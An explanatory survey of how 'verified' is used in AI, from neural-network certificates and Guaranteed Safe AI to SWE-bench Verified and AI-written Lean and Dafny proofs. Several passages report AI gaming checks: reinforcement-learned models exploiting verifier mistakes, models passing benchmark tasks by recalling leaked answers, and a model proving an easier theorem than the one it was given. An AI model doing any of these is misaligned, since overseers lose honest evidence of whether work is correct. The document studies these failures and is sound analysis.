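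How much this reduces certified accuracy depends on the task. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of MNIST images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring the network's rounding before deployment raised it to 27.52%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images.

Unlike the Dafny certifier, the new certifier is itself unverified. Murray proved the theory of rounding in Rocq, a program for checking proofs, but the certifier that produced these results is separate Python code. The theory also leaves out hardware-specific shortcuts that depart from standard rounding.

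### How large the verified networks are

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results for thirteen tools. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

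The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters (the numbers that training sets) to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just a single pixel. A large parameter count also doesn't always make a network hard to verify, because networks with few inputs are easier to check, and one with up to 67 million parameters had just two inputs. One set of problems tested verifiers on transformers, the design behind current language models. Its two image classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Transformers also appeared in a set of image-generating networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, but those had only five inputs.

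Networks designed for certification can be larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the Lipschitz approach to models with billions of parameters, using an architecture that limits the Lipschitz constant. People cannot directly apply this approach to an existing language model because standard attention layers, a central part of transformers, have no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

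The competition includes a language task, safeNLP. One of its two networks detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that takes 30 of those numbers as input. The proposers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. A proof covers every point in that box, but not rewordings that fall outside it.

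The competition does not yet require a checkable proof, though Ladner and colleagues call compulsory proofs a longer-term goal. If a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers accept the result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug.

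Rounding affected the scoring too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples on a fixed version of the software and stopped allowing any margin on the inputs. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other setups.

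### Which uses of "verified" hold up

A result from a theoretically sound verifier can properly be called "verified" because it has a specification, a model and a proof. The model can use real arithmetic as long as readers know that it does. Anyone who applies the result to the deployed network, which runs in finite-precision arithmetic, is claiming more than the verifier proved.

In the competition, the meaning of "verified" has also drifted to include results from testing. SobolBox tries selected inputs and searches for a violation near the most promising ones. Its developer describes its reports that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". The results list 115 of these reports for ACAS Xu under "Verified", in the same column as proofs. Nobody refuted any of the 115.

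Papers use "certified" no more consistently than "verified". Jia and Rinard use "certification" for verifiers that sometimes have to return "unknown", whereas Brau and colleagues use it for computing a distance from an input within which the network's output cannot change. Brau and colleagues also count randomized smoothing as certification, although it takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input and its guarantees hold only with a chosen probability.

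A usable claim specifies the property, the inputs and the arithmetic. For Murray's MNIST result, it could read, "For 9,517 of 10,000 test images, the network's answer is correct and stays the same for every image within Euclidean distance 0.3, when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic that rounds each operation to the nearest value." By Cohn's standard, the claim also needs a sentence saying that the program that checked this has not itself been proved correct.

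## Guaranteed safe AI and what its guarantee covers

A robustness certificate covers a network's outputs, but people who worry about dangerous AI mostly care about what happens when somebody or something acts on those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending verification to these consequences. It argues that testing cannot give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems, because testers may miss the worst failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

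Guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier gives some assurance that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

### The definition, clause by clause

Under the paper's Definition 3.1, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if these three parts together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it and three conditions hold.

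The first condition is that the specification encodes "societal risk criteria", ideally ones that people have settled by collective deliberation. For example, a regulator might accept a one-in-a-million chance of a toxic leak each year. The guarantee could then be valid even if a leak occurred.

The second condition is that the verifier must supply a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance". A proof certificate provides formal verification in the ordinary sense. A probabilistic bound can be just as rigorous if somebody has proved that the chance of failure is below a stated number. An asymptotic guarantee is much weaker, because it means that an estimate would approach the right answer if the computer ran forever. Anyone who stops the computer after a day may not know how far off the estimate is.

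Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input, but only given unlimited time. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked, level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above, yet the definition includes asymptotic guarantees, which they place at levels 6 and 7. In formal methods, only verifiers at levels 9 and 10 would count as sound.

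The third condition is that the world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, "conservatively overapproximates" them, meaning that it allows for more than can really happen. A proof about the model also holds in reality if the model includes everything that could really happen, but the verifier does not check whether it does.

An appendix to the paper makes the same definition formal. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the system's possible actions and O its possible observations. A world model is a function

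$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and the next state. The set can contain several distributions because modellers cannot always put a single probability on something, such as what a person will do. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for acting) and a world model. The verifier "computes or estimates" that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, though none of these functions takes the real world as an input.

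### A worked example: a tank that must not overflow

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank that overflows at 10 metres. Once a minute, a neural network reads the level from a sensor and opens or closes the inlet valve.

- Specification: the level never exceeds 10 metres.
- World model: the level rises by at most 0.3 metres a minute when the valve is open, and does not rise when it is closed. The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres.
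- Verifier: it proves that the network closes the valve whenever the reading is 9.5 metres or more.

If the reading is 9.5 metres or more, the valve closes and the level cannot rise. If the reading is lower, the true level is below 9.7 metres, so a minute later it is still below 10. A tank that starts at or below 10 metres therefore never overflows.

The specification assumes that only overflow matters. A network that keeps the valve shut forever would satisfy it, even if pumps downstream ran dry and burned out. The world model assumes that nobody installs a stronger pump, that the valve closes immediately on command, that no rain gets in and that the sensor stays clean. The verifier adds the assumptions from the previous section that its code is correct and that the network runs in the arithmetic the proof describes.

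A cautious engineer could raise the limit from 0.3 metres to 0.6 in case somebody installs a stronger pump. The proof would then fail unless the network closed the valve at 9.2 metres instead of 9.5. This over-approximation makes the guarantee more trustworthy but leaves some of the tank's capacity unused.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

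$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the chance ε of a jammed valve or some other surprise is one in a million per minute, the guaranteed probability of no overflow is 99.86% for a day and 59% for a year, although the proof's conclusion was that the tank would never overflow. The true probability could be higher, since not every surprise causes a spill. But ε has to be estimated from maintenance records and tests, the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on.

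They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If the level rises by 0.4 metres in a minute, the model is wrong, and a backup system could shut a second valve. The backup needs a model too, though it can be simpler. They suggest approving a system only for a limited period and then verifying it again. This helps only if somebody inspects the plant between verifications, because 365 daily guarantees of 99.86% still multiply to 59%.

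### "Verified AI" before 2024

Sanjit Seshia, one of the seventeen, had already worked with a similar structure. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first published July 2016) describes a verifier that takes as input a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property. It outputs yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no.

They define "Verified AI" as the goal of building systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness", so a system could qualify without a proof. They use "formal verification" even more broadly, for "any verification technique that uses some aspect of formal methods", including best-effort searches by simulation for violations of a formal specification. They note that others call such methods "semi-formal".

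This is drift, because such a search is a form of testing. Under this usage, even RSRE's simulations of VIPER might count as formal verification. Seshia and colleagues explain their usage near the start, so a careful reader will not be misled, but someone who sees only "formally verified" in a later summary will not know about that explanation.

They also had doubts about the kind of modelling that Definition 3.1 would later require. In rush-hour traffic, they wrote, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and an over-approximate model would probably produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. They suggested looking for assumptions that the car can check as it drives. They also proposed writing specifications for the whole car, such as a minimum distance from other objects, because nobody knows how to specify correct object recognition. The 2024 paper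 takes up both ideas.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the 2024 proposal, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the landing software. Their result covered bugs in the program, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. He adds that engineers estimate how often bridges and drones will fail, but they call these figures estimates, not guarantees.

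Steve Omohundro, another of the seventeen, replied that physicists do have the rules. He cited physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers also have formal models of their fields, backed by experiments. Others pointed out that nobody can compute most everyday events from the fundamental laws, and that engineers fill the gaps with approximations fitted to measurements. In the tank example, the limit of 0.3 metres a minute would come from the pump's data sheet, and no law of physics ensures that the pump on site matches its data sheet.

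Dickson's next objection is that even perfect rules need data about the starting conditions. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that a molecule's toxicity to people depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply.

Omohundro's answer was that a proof does not always require a simulation. A weight on a frictionless spring conserves its energy:

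$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 = E$$

The spring can therefore never stretch further than √(2E/k). To use this limit, an engineer needs only an upper bound on the energy, not the weight's exact position and speed. Another participant doubted that a complex neural network has such a neat limit. Omohundro agreed that an intelligent system's behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but said people can still prove that it stays within certain constraints. That is a good answer where a designer can find such a constraint, as in the tank, but nobody has one for the effects of a new virus on the human body.

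The virus matters because both sides discuss machines that make DNA to order. Dalrymple and colleagues make two proposals. The first is for machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", a requirement that engineers could specify with a list of forbidden sequences. The second is for a system that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. This is a strong objection to the second proposal but mostly doesn't apply to the first, although a machine with a list would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

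Dickson also argues that proofs about physical products would be worth a lot of money, so if they were practical, some would exist by now. Omohundro accepted this as some evidence of difficulty, but replied that writing proofs has been slow work for people and that AI would soon make it easy. He also said that the halting problem is no obstacle, because engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. The more recent *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no finite verifier can certify every policy-compliant system of arbitrarily high complexity, but this does not undermine Omohundro's point, because an engineer needs to certify only the system she is building.

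A reply to Omohundro raised a harder problem. A programmer can prove that her program does what she intended, but its ordinary requests might still trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule that out, she would need a formal description of every system the program might reach. Omohundro mainly aims to verify the servers and other infrastructure themselves, so that attacks on them fail. He admits that older systems would stay vulnerable during the transition.

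Finally, Dickson asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or a chatbot they reach over the internet. Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and also one of the seventeen, propose hardware that reveals tampering. People who assess such evidence routinely ask the same question. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states that the quality of a formal proof as evidence depends partly on the match between the verified model and the implemented system.

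### Hatfield-Dodds on overclaiming

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for contributing to their paper, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. He likes formal verification, but in the talk he objected to papers that he thought substantially overclaimed.

He first objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the model that runs. The results in the previous section mostly support him, apart from specially designed networks such as LipNeXt. The 2024 proposal partly avoids the problem, because the verifier can check an AI system's output instead of its weights. For example, if the AI writes a program for the tank, the verifier needs to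 examine only that program.

His second complaint is that somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply in their paper that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model they are at least written down where a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to build world models, but writing the assumptions down does not make them more likely to be true.

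Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can replace machine learning. He argues that explicit programs will not outperform learned ones at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using learned systems and someone will have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't expect AI to remain a tool, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and passing the answer to a robot. Omohundro responded that formal methods are underrated and that any approach that works against powerful AI must use them. Hatfield-Dodds would keep them as part of a wider portfolio. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a portfolio, so the two sides are closer on that point than the talk's title suggests.

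### From "provable" to "quantitative" in policy

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can) should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to the ban on selling drugs whose makers cannot say what percentage of patients will have bad side effects.

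The two standards are very different. Earlier in the talk, Tegmark explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Drug companies instead give the drug to a sample of patients, count the side effects and estimate a rate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this sort of empirical evidence insufficient for the most dangerous AI. Test results could therefore satisfy a law that required "quantitative safety bounds" but not one that required "provable" bounds.

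Tegmark's demonstration supports a much narrower claim. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the resulting algorithm adds all numbers correctly. He called it a toy example. Addition has an exact specification and needs no model of the outside world, so the example avoids the parts of the problem that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds consider hardest.

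*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers the same research under the heading "Guaranteed safety by design". It describes programmes to design AI systems that "are guaranteed to meet their specification", or that meet it with a probability that developers can guarantee. This description sounds stricter than Definition 3.1 because it leaves out asymptotic guarantees. It also leaves out the words "with respect to the world model", so a policymaker who read only the opening sentence would not learn that the guarantee depends on a world model. World models appear later as one of several lines of research, with the remark that they "remain challenging to construct". The passage describes research aims and does not say that anyone has built such a system.

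### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed and first directed. The programme's original plan was close to the 2024 paper. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, "thus acting as a safety guarantee for the AI model or system".

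In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. This partly supports Omohundro's prediction that AI would make proofs easier to produce, but it does not show whether Dickson was right that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications.

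ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, also one of the seventeen, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to modelling and verification tools, and is due to end in late 2027.

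ARIA said in 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", and it says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the core mission is the same. The work on mathematical tools has continued, but the stated aims have changed. The gatekeeper was supposed to provide a guarantee about an AI system's behaviour, whereas the 2026 aim is for AI agents to produce code, control systems and models that carry their own guarantees. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not to objections like Dickson's.

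The new aim has better precedents. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including attacks on a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA's *Funded projects* page, from later in 2026, lists cybersecurity funding as still open.

Ammann is also fairly exact about what a guarantee covers, writing that a planning tool's recommendations could carry "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". She adds that as AI takes over the proofs, people will need to examine the specifications and assumptions most carefully. Her list of the programme's unsolved problems includes Dickson's question about whether a proof applies to the system in front of the user.

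## Verifiers and verified benchmarks in language-model work

ARIA expects AI systems to write the proofs in its programme, and language models already write many proofs and a great deal of ordinary code. Researchers who train and test these models use "verify" for at least four operations: checking a proof about a program with a proof checker, running a program against a set of tests, comparing an answer with an answer key, and scoring an answer with a learned verifier, which is a model trained for that purpose. Only the first is verification in the formal-methods sense, and a wrong program can pass all four.

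### One wrong program and four checks

Suppose somebody asks a language model for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the model writes this:

```
best = 0
for each number n in the list:
    if n > best, set best to n
return best
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] the program correctly returns 7. For [−3, −1] it returns 0, which isn't in the list at all.

A proof checker will accept this program if the specification only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The variable "best" never decreases, and once the loop has passed a number, "best" is at least that large. The proof is valid, but the specification should also have required the result to be a member of the list.

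A precondition, which is a condition on the inputs that the program may assume, can hide the same fault if it is too narrow. If it allows only lists with at least one positive number, the program meets even the full specification. Language models do write overly narrow preconditions. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code that comes with proofs, a model required a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list, although the task also allowed the two to be equal.

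The program also passes tests on [5, 3, 7], [2, 9] and [4], because whoever wrote the tests didn't think of negative numbers. Matching an answer key is a weaker check still if the key holds only one question and its final answer, such as 7 for [5, 3, 7]. A program that always returns the last number would match that key, and so would a model that answers the question directly and reasons that 7 must be the largest because it comes last.

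A learned verifier might read the program and return 0.96, its estimate of the probability that the program is correct. A high score would be unsurprising because the program closely resembles a correct one. But nobody can tell from this score which lists the program handles correctly.

The four checks also differ in what it takes to expose the fault. A sound proof checker given the full specification and no precondition could not accept the program, because no valid proof exists. More tests would expose the fault only if one of them contained a list of negative numbers.

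### From learned verifiers to verifiable rewards

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI popularized learned verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected about 8,500 school mathematics problems and had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one it scored highest. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered in a single attempt.

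Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. The labels counted solutions as correct if they reached the right answer, even through bad reasoning. Results also began to get worse when the verifier chose among more than about 400 solutions, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. A sound verifier would reject every wrong solution, however large the pool, so calling the trained model a "verifier" is drift in the word's meaning, although the paper explains exactly what the model does.

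This weakness matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a learned verifier gives the reward, training can teach the model to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used a fixed program instead to train their Tülu 3 models (2024), and called the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The program gives a reward only if, for example, the final answer matches the answer key. DeepSeek's R1 model (2025) made the approach widely known. Its developers used answer keys for mathematics and tests for code, and avoided learned reward models in its main reasoning training because the model might exploit them.

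"Verifiable" here means that a program can check the outcome. This is an improvement on a learned score because the rule is written down and anyone can inspect it. But the check still relies on tests and answer keys. The faulty program above would earn the full reward if every test list contained a positive number, and so would a program that stored the test lists with their answers.

Other papers use "verification" for both fixed rules and learned scores. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe software that checks reports on damaged medical devices. For dates and serial numbers, it compares the report with the source by rule. For free text, its neural part turns sentences into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The free-text check detected 72% of fabrications. Sigloch and Benzmüller state that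 the neural part offers "only probabilistic confidence", but "verification" in the title covers both parts.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Most of these tests come from the projects' developers, who wrote them to check their own fixes rather than to grade anyone else's.

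The tests could therefore be unfair. One task concerned a scikit-learn option that had no effect. A solution passed only if it issued a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the process removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many of the hardest as it could. GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original benchmark, solved 33.2% of the new one.

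The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified has its everyday meaning, that people checked the tasks. Nobody verifies the solutions, which only have to pass the tests. The reviewers rated every task for tests that reject correct solutions, but they could report tests that accept wrong ones only in a box for other comments. People who build sound verifiers worry more about accepting something wrong than about rejecting something correct. OpenAI's focus on wrongly rejected solutions was sensible, because it was using the benchmark to track dangerous abilities and was worried about underestimating them. But a high score is not evidence that the accepted code is free of bugs.

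By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know why models still failed the rest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%, which is 82 tasks:

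- 49 had tests that insisted on a particular implementation. In one, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a working solution with any other name failed.
- 26 had tests for things outside the description. In one, the tests covered three bugs and the description only one.
- 7 had other faults.

OpenAI's introduction attributes all 82 faulty tasks to tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed account also counts faulty descriptions. The 59.4% figure covers only the audited tasks, which the auditors picked because they were hard for o3. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so at least that share is faulty, and a model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%.

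Some models passed such tasks anyway, because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description leaves out, and the model's reasoning text shows it recalling the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of it for some tasks. OpenAI had warned of this risk in 2024, because the tasks and their solutions are public.

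OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it upgraded its own test setup in February 2026 and retested key models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, well below what OpenAI's audit implies. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 do not work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. These omissions probably change scores very little. Epoch AI estimates that leaving out its 16 tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 percentage points.

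### Who writes the specification

The faults in SWE-bench Verified were in the tests, and running the tests more carefully would not have revealed them. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, therefore proposes to grade verification schemes by who supplies the thing they check against. The paper, from August 2026, has six levels:

- L0: the model under test, or another language model, declares the answer correct.
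- L1: fixed rules taken from the problem itself, such as a required format.
- L2: an independent source, such as an answer key or a measurement.
- L3: a formal system that can settle one property completely.
- L4: a formal system that can do this for a whole class of properties.
- L5: a system that could do it for every property, which Yin argues is impossible.

The main boundary is between L2 and L3. An L2 check can confirm that the proposed answers are correct, but not whether any are missing. In one of Yin's experiments, a problem had two solutions, 0 and 2. The system proposed only 2, which passed when the checker substituted it into the problem. An L3 check solved for the full set and found that 0 was missing.

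Yin also reviewed 17 papers on "layered" or "hierarchical" verification and found five meanings of "level": how finely a checker divides a text, how advanced the mathematics is, what action the result should trigger, which part of a system is being checked, and where the standard of correctness comes from. A checker with three levels may check claims, sentences and documents but rely on the same language model's fallible judgment for all three. Yin judged 11 of the papers from their abstracts, so the review is better evidence that the five meanings exist than of how common each is.

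The grading also has problems. Yin puts DiVERSE, a learned verifier, at L2 because its training labels came from an answer key. But DiVERSE has no key when it scores a new solution, and it can be wrong. Yin lowered the grade of another system, Factcheck-GPT, for a very similar reason. Language models that applied the procedure without seeing Yin's answers agreed with Yin only moderately (0.43 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No person other than Yin has applied the procedure yet.

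Even so, it is useful to ask who wrote the specification, particularly when a language model wrote both the specification and the program. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) studied this case in Dafny, the language that Tobler and colleagues used for their certifier. They took the prompt from an earlier system and had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 164 short tasks, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs.

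A Dafny program states what its result must satisfy in an "ensures" clause. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no such clause, so Dafny had proved things like termination but nothing about whether the answers were right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating the other 98.1% as meaningless, since a clause can state a full requirement without referring to anything else, but at most 5.3% had any clause at all. The programs were mostly fine, with 92.6% of all attempts passing the basic tests, but in most cases those tests were the only reason to trust the answers.

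Their own system rejects programs whose clauses do not refer to the specification. On two sets of tasks in the programming language Rust, it produced 1,080 and 1,545 fully verified solutions, of which 11.5% and 14.8% failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications and mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests. For the 1,316 solutions in the second set that passed, they also turned each specification into a program and checked whether it accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of these solutions, 535 (40.7%) passed this and the accompanying checks, so a correct program can easily come with a specification that a wrong program would also satisfy.

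Vempaty and colleagues ask anyone who publishes an acceptance rate to also publish at least one check of the specifications. This seems a modest request, since without such a check the only figure reported would have been an acceptance rate of 99.1%.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

A project that Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced in October 2026 uses "verified" in the strict sense. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says the work runs to a billion lines of Rocq, a proof language.

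The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether any crash it. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs such tests on many libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

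This holds for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, and a fuzz test can try only a minute fraction of them. The theorem does not cover larger files, so one might still cause a crash. The proofs also rely on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of chip designs. Compiling the library for a different chip produces different machine code, and the proof does not automatically carry over. It also does not cover other programs that call the library in ways the entry points don't.

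The property is also narrow. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, provided it never crashed. Proving it is still useful because many serious security holes are memory errors, and the property is much easier to state than what a decoder should do with every possible file. The specification, the model and the proof are all present, and the range of inputs is explicit.

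### Checking the statement of a theorem

A proof checker settles whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, but people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. The difficulty of that judgment depends mostly on the statement and very little on the length of the proof.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is close to the easiest kind to check. In September 2026 Claude finished a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives the proof's length as 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem's statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. A mathematician can check a formal version of that in minutes, and Anthropic compared its version with one already in Lean's main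 mathematical library.

Small slips in the statement would still matter. Without the word "positive", it is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If someone accidentally required n to be both above 2 and below 2, the statement would be trivially true, because no such n exists. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

*Updates* (2026), a blog post about proofs in Lean, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof merely because Lean accepts the file. It recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other tools to check that the finished proofs match them. This check catches a model that proves an easier theorem than the one it was given, but it does not help if the statement in the folder is wrong.

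For ordinary software, stating what to prove is usually the difficult part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) responds to a report from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, that asking a language model to formalise some of the company's software led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, accept that the bugs were real. But they argue that having the language model do everything does not yet establish whether the code is correct, and that the hard work has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and formal models. Keles, who is optimistic about the field, also complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

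*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes Google's use of AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's code, including that stealing the current keys does not reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean checked every proof against the approved version. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines whose correctness Lean cannot establish, containing the specifications and a description of how the chip behaves. These lines are 1/250 the length of the proofs but still as long as several novels, and someone has to read them and decide whether they are right.

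## Mechanistic interpretability: from a method to a community

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish his work from a method that many of his colleagues distrusted. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how others later extended the term, first to any study of a network's internals and then to a community of researchers, whatever methods they used.

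### From saliency maps to circuits

At the time, people mostly explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. A map that highlights the wheels in a photograph of a car shows which part of the picture mattered, but not what the network computed from it. Researchers were also losing confidence in the maps. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, some methods still produced much the same map.

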